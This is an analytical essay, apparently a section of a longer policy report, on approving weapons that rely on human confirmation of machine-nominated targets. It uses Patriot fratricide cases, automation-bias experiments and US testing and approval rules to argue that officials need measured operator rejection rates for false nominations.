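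If expecting a trick and being watched by an evaluator both make crews more sceptical, a bad test result is more informative than a good one. Crews who accept many false nominations in such a test would probably accept at least as many in war. The prewar exercises in which Patriot crews would have shot down friendly aircraft were a warning of this kind. Crews who reject nearly all false nominations may do so partly because they are looking for the trick, so the Army should expect them to do somewhat worse in combat.

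## What does the case imply for approving weapons that need human confirmation?

An official who approves a weapon that needs human confirmation is approving a machine and its operators together. The weapon can be acceptable even if the machine picks some wrong targets, as long as the operators refuse enough of them. Hawley wrote in his 2007 review that the Army had assumed Patriot crews would make up for the computer's classification errors but had never tested that assumption. Armed forces could use the same reasoning to approve very different weapons.

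### From a known error rate to an approved weapon

The reasoning for approval starts from a sound test result, the rate at which the machine wrongly nominates targets. The developer, or the service that wants the weapon, answers that trained operators will catch these errors. Nobody measures how many they catch, and the official approves the weapon on the understanding that a person confirms every shot.

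The tests covered only the machine, so the approval does not follow from the evidence. To estimate the weapon's error rate from the machine's, the official needs to know how often operators reject the machine's errors, but he has only a promise that a person will confirm each shot. If he calls the risk acceptable because of that promise, he is in effect assuming a high rejection rate, even if he never writes down a number. The Army's approval decisions for Patriot are not public, so this is a reconstruction from Hawley's account, and nobody has shown that an Army official argued in exactly these steps.

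Suppose a weapon will make 1,000 nominations in a campaign, and tests show that 4 per cent of them, or 40, will be false. The official will accept up to five wrong engagements. If operators reject 95 per cent of the false nominations, as the developer assumes, two get through and the weapon passes. If testers then find that operators reject only 70 per cent, 12 get through and the weapon fails, although the machine has not changed. To stay within the limit with these operators, the developer would have to cut the false nominations from 40 to 16.

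If operators catch 70 per cent of errors rather than 95 per cent, the share they let through rises from 5 to 30 per cent. Slightly overestimating how well operators catch errors can therefore add more risk than a lot of careful work on the machine removes.

### How far does the analogy hold?

The Patriot crews had a symbol on a screen and between a few seconds and a minute to decide. An operator who confirms targets for an armed drone may have several minutes and video against which to check the machine's label. The performance of the 2003 crews is therefore not a sound estimate of how that operator will perform.

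But the extra minutes can disappear if the machine supplies more targets. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. One officer reviewing them all would have about two and a half working days per target in the first case and less than ten minutes in the second. These figures are only illustrative, but militaries do use such systems to save time. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that in the 2026 war against Iran the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

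Imagery also helps only with errors that are visible in it. A picture may show that a supposed missile launcher is a farm vehicle, but not who is inside a building.

Another objection is that at most one of the fatal incidents, the Tornado, was a failure of confirm mode, because the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was apparently in automatic mode. One incident is far too few to show how often confirmation fails. The argument against approving a weapon without measuring that rate still holds, because the Army lacked that evidence whatever mode the batteries were in. The assumption that operators will catch errors is just as untested when they look at video as when they look at radar symbols.

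Hawley remarked that an inadequately trained crew makes a system "de facto" fully automated. If that is right, a requirement for human confirmation should give an official little reassurance. Hawley has 35 years' experience of Patriot, but the remark is a judgement, not a measurement, and it is literally true only of a crew that approves everything the system proposes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Measuring how often a particular crew rejects the system's proposals would at least show what such a label means in practice for that crew.

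Newer weapons that use machine learning may be harder to supervise than Patriot because they may have no explicit rules to examine. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that published proposals on autonomous weapons in 2026, points out that Patriot and Aegis do follow such rules, which engineers can trace. The British board could examine Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles and conclude that they were too broad. A machine-learning system learns from examples instead, so trainers may be unable to tell operators which mistakes to expect.

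A system's errors can also vary by location. According to the group, Maven's developers had trained its image recognition on pictures from earlier American theatres, and it was not useful for tracking refugees in Ukraine until they added pictures from there. A rejection rate measured in one region may not hold in another, because operators would face different mistakes. An enemy might also cause mistakes deliberately. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting tape on the sign. A person would easily catch that mistake, but an enemy would look for tricks that also fool people.

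### What do experiments show about people who confirm machine targets?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports a study that used a detailed replica of an AI system that supports military targeting. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The participants showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias.

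Shereshevsky, a law lecturer in Haifa, describes apparently the same experiment, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, especially if many civilians might die. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, but he thinks legal scholars have too readily assumed that people will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends.

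His result is a good reason not to assume that operators accept everything. But reluctance to approve targets is different from the ability to tell right ones from wrong ones, so the result is not a rejection rate for false targets. An officer who refuses 40 per cent of the machine's targets at random will refuse 40 per cent of the real ones as well as 40 per cent of the false ones. Neither Shereshevsky nor the abstract gives the share of false targets that participants refused.

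When the participants received more detailed information, they approved the machine's targets as readily as those from human officers. That is an improvement if the targets are right, but a fuller explanation may also make wrong targets easier to approve. A test of a weapon that explains why it nominated a target should therefore include false targets with convincing explanations.

The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues is a related warning. Cadets identified aircraft with the help of advice that was sometimes wrong. The researchers told them in some trials that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. It made almost no difference whether the adviser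 was described as an AI or a person.

Kahn and her co-authors see this as a sign of sensible trust, since the cadets responded to information about reliability. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets couldn't have known this, and it was reasonable for them to believe the description. If operators respond the same way to hearing that a weapon has passed its tests, approving the weapon could itself lower the rejection rate. The Army's confidence in Patriot after 1991 may have had a similar effect on its crews.

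The cadets' low error rate also covers only rounds where they could check the advice against the picture. The researchers left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three identifying features was hidden, because nobody could verify the answer. That makes sense for measuring bias, but the isolated battery that fired at the Tornado was in much the same position as a cadet in one of the harder rounds.

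Evidence from real operations is disputed. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which a reader quoted on Schneier on Security, reports that the Israeli system Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets early in the Gaza campaign and that many operators trusted it strongly. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Settling that dispute would show how long operators took to decide, but not how often they rejected a target.

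The two experiments suggest that people can trust a machine too little in one setting and too much in another, so an official cannot apply a figure from either one to a different weapon.

### Do current rules demand a measured rejection rate?

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023. According to the Department's summary, designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, and a weapon must have shown suitable performance "under realistic conditions". An official could read the performance requirement as covering the crew as well as the machine. But neither requirement includes a rejection rate, and a developer could argue that an approval button and good scores for the machine satisfy both.

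The directive requires an extra review by senior officials for most autonomous weapons, before development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, if they have no autonomous mode. The exemption is reasonable if operators refuse wrong targets, but a programme does not have to show that they do.

Hawley has seen a vague requirement like this before. For about 20 years, he writes, systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Officials and developers would confidently say they had met the requirement even when that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

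On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the signing, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or limited operators' judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and there appears to be no public report of a new version. Yearly reviews could be useful if each considered new test results, but a faster schedule leaves less time to produce those results.

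The Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems comes closest to requiring a measure of how often users reject false nominations, because the unexpected behaviour that users must recognise could include such nominations. But it sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials, so a programme could comply with a handful of demonstrations.

Like Patriot, anti-drone weapons may have to pick out enemies in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to get these weapons to units faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approving officials must weigh the risk of delay and use test results that another service or agency has already accepted. They should grant interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues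 ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that apparently the same memo was reissued in November.

A service can sensibly reuse another service's test of a radar, but reusing its crews' rejection rate is riskier because the new unit may have had less training or may work near a busy airfield. Under the memo, a delivered system counts as a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. A measured rejection rate would be one way to show that they can use it safely, but the memo does not require one.

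### Would a legal review catch the problem?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party, and the United States, which is not, reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy. The article does not prescribe a review method, so it does not require a rejection rate.

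A lawyer reviewing a weapon may need evidence of how well its operators catch the machine's errors. If the machine sometimes nominates civilians as targets and its developer relies on operators to refuse them, the lawyer cannot estimate how often the weapon will hit civilians from the machine's error rate alone. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that current tests of AI models do not adequately assess how people interact with AI under stress or whether they rely on it too much.

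The law of armed conflict does not generally prohibit a mistaken attack on one's own side. It is mainly concerned with civilians, prisoners, the wounded and unnecessary suffering. A lawyer could therefore have found Patriot lawful without considering the risk that it would shoot down a returning Tornado. Testers and commanders were responsible for preventing that.

Under Hegseth's memo, lawyers should finish their review of an anti-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. They cannot commission a test of crews in that time, so the test results must be in the file when the review starts.

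### Who would do the measuring?

The armed services run most operational tests themselves. The Pentagon's test office, which wrote the Patriot assessments of 1998 and 2005, checks their plans and reports independently on the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office's exact size in late 2026 is unclear, and the cut does not by itself prove that tests have become worse.

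An office of 46 people can still insist that a test plan include false nominations, but it will find it harder to monitor the test itself. In the 2006 Patriot test, planners rewrote events when crews struggled, and an outsider could have judged the effect only by following the exercise closely. A smaller office can follow tests that closely for fewer weapons.

Congress may also give some of the testing to the future users. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The House has not adopted the provision. Such a command would have easy access to the ordinary crews that testers need, and could start measuring early. But it would also want the weapons, which could put pressure on its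 testers, as the wish to release new Patriot software did to Hawley's team in 2006. If the command did its own testing, somebody outside it should at least see the raw counts of false nominations and refusals.

### How much should an official count on confirmation?

Estimates based on the 40 false nominations in the earlier example vary widely with how the official treats the operators. The table assumes a measured rejection rate of 70 per cent and restrictions that keep the weapon away from places where it makes most of its errors.

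| Approach | False nominations | Rejection rate used | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the developer's assumption | 40 | 95% | 2 |
| Count confirmation only at its measured rate | 40 | 70% | 12 |
| Give confirmation no weight | 40 | 0% | 40 |
| Restrict use, and count the measured rate | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Rely on commanders and training without a test | 40 | Unknown | Unknown |

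Counting the measured rate at which crews reject false nominations seems the best starting point, because it gives crews credit only if they perform well. Small samples call for some caution, though. If crews reject 42 of 60 false nominations, the rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent lower bound is about 59 per cent even if the trials are independent. An official who used the lower bound would expect 16 wrong engagements instead of 12. The official would also need a new measurement whenever the software, the training or the theatre changed.

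Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, writes in Military Times that a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is "a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It stopped so often with meaningless error messages that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died. Dickerson thinks an illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight because it creates unjustified confidence.

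A confirmation step can become worthless, as it did with the Therac-25, but it does not always. The cadets at West Point refused most of the wrong advice, and if Riggs's account is right, the officers of Alpha Battery saved a pilot by holding their fire. An official can reasonably count the operators' help as zero for a weapon that nobody has tested, because this puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that operators will help. If a good test then shows that they do help, and the official still counts their help as zero, he or she will overestimate the danger and might reject a weapon that protects people.

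Restrictions on use reduce the number of false nominations, so they help even if operators are poor at refusing false nominations. In 2003 the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire, a drastic restriction that removed most of the missile defence. A narrower rule might allow confirm mode only where crews have a working link to the wider air picture. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants each military AI system to have a document listing the settings for which it is not certified. Hawley's view also fits this approach, since he accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack and thinks trust should always depend on the situation.

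Restrictions are hard to keep in wartime, however, and the Pentagon has resisted some that came from outside. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026 foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would shift crews from confirm mode towards veto mode. Measurements made in confirm mode would then no longer apply, because a crew that withholds approval from 70 per cent of false targets may not stop 70 per cent of launches at false targets in time.

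A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That would be true even if the human approved every false target.

### Can commanders and training replace the measurement?

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn agrees with Dickerson that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But she proposes a different remedy, in which militaries use their unusual control over their own people, through training, doctrine and testing. She also warns that human control can make things worse. For example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick when taking off from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

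The carrier example is a good argument against requiring human control everywhere. It is less useful for judging target identification, because catapult launches are much alike and the Navy can find out which method causes fewer crashes. An official would want the same kind of comparison for a weapon, counting wrong engagements and missed enemies with and without the operator.

Command also affects how operators use the time they have. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether people exercise judgement or treat it as a delay. If a commander praises crews for speed, they have a reason to approve quickly, as Patriot crews had when certification rewarded fast drills. The article also warns that a system may filter out the alternatives and show the commander a single "best" target, so he never learns of another explanation or a better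 choice. Even a good rejection rate would not reveal this failure, so testers would also have to check what the system filtered out.

Relying on commanders alone repeats the Army's mistake unless somebody tests whether it works. Hawley recommends more experience, harder cases in training and a habit of wariness, but he writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such machines. Similarly, according to The Cove, the Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard a commander must meet when he acts on an AI's strike recommendation within 90 seconds. Without a standard, a court or an inquiry could blame him for failing at something nobody had shown to be possible.

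### Would a minimum decision time or a certificate help?

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exempt defensive systems where no delay is acceptable. The group bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It says that people need at least three seconds to form a basic understanding of a situation, and that their understanding improves little after about seven.

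The proposal would rule out the most extreme cases, in which nobody could react. But the group also writes that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. By the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so the rule would not have helped. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, commanders had added a delay by putting launchers on standby, but in Hawley's account the order to make them ready set off an automatic launch. Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption anyway. The group calls the minimum a precondition for oversight and not a guarantee of it.

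It also proposes a certificate that developers would need before they win a contract. They would have to document the system's training data, known failures and suitable uses. This documentation could give trainers the information about errors that Patriot crews lacked. The certificate could not include a realistic rejection rate, because no ordinary crews would have trained on the finished weapon by then. An official would need a second decision point, after units have trained and before they take the weapon to war.

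The official can then approve the weapon for some conditions and not others. If crews reject 90 per cent of false nominations with a working data link and 50 per cent without one, 40 false nominations lead to four wrong engagements with the link and 20 without it. If the limit is five wrong engagements, he could approve confirm mode only for batteries that have the link. A battery without it, such as one whose communications equipment is still on a ship, would need permission to fire from someone with a wider view of the airspace, and would fail to intercept some real missiles while it waited.
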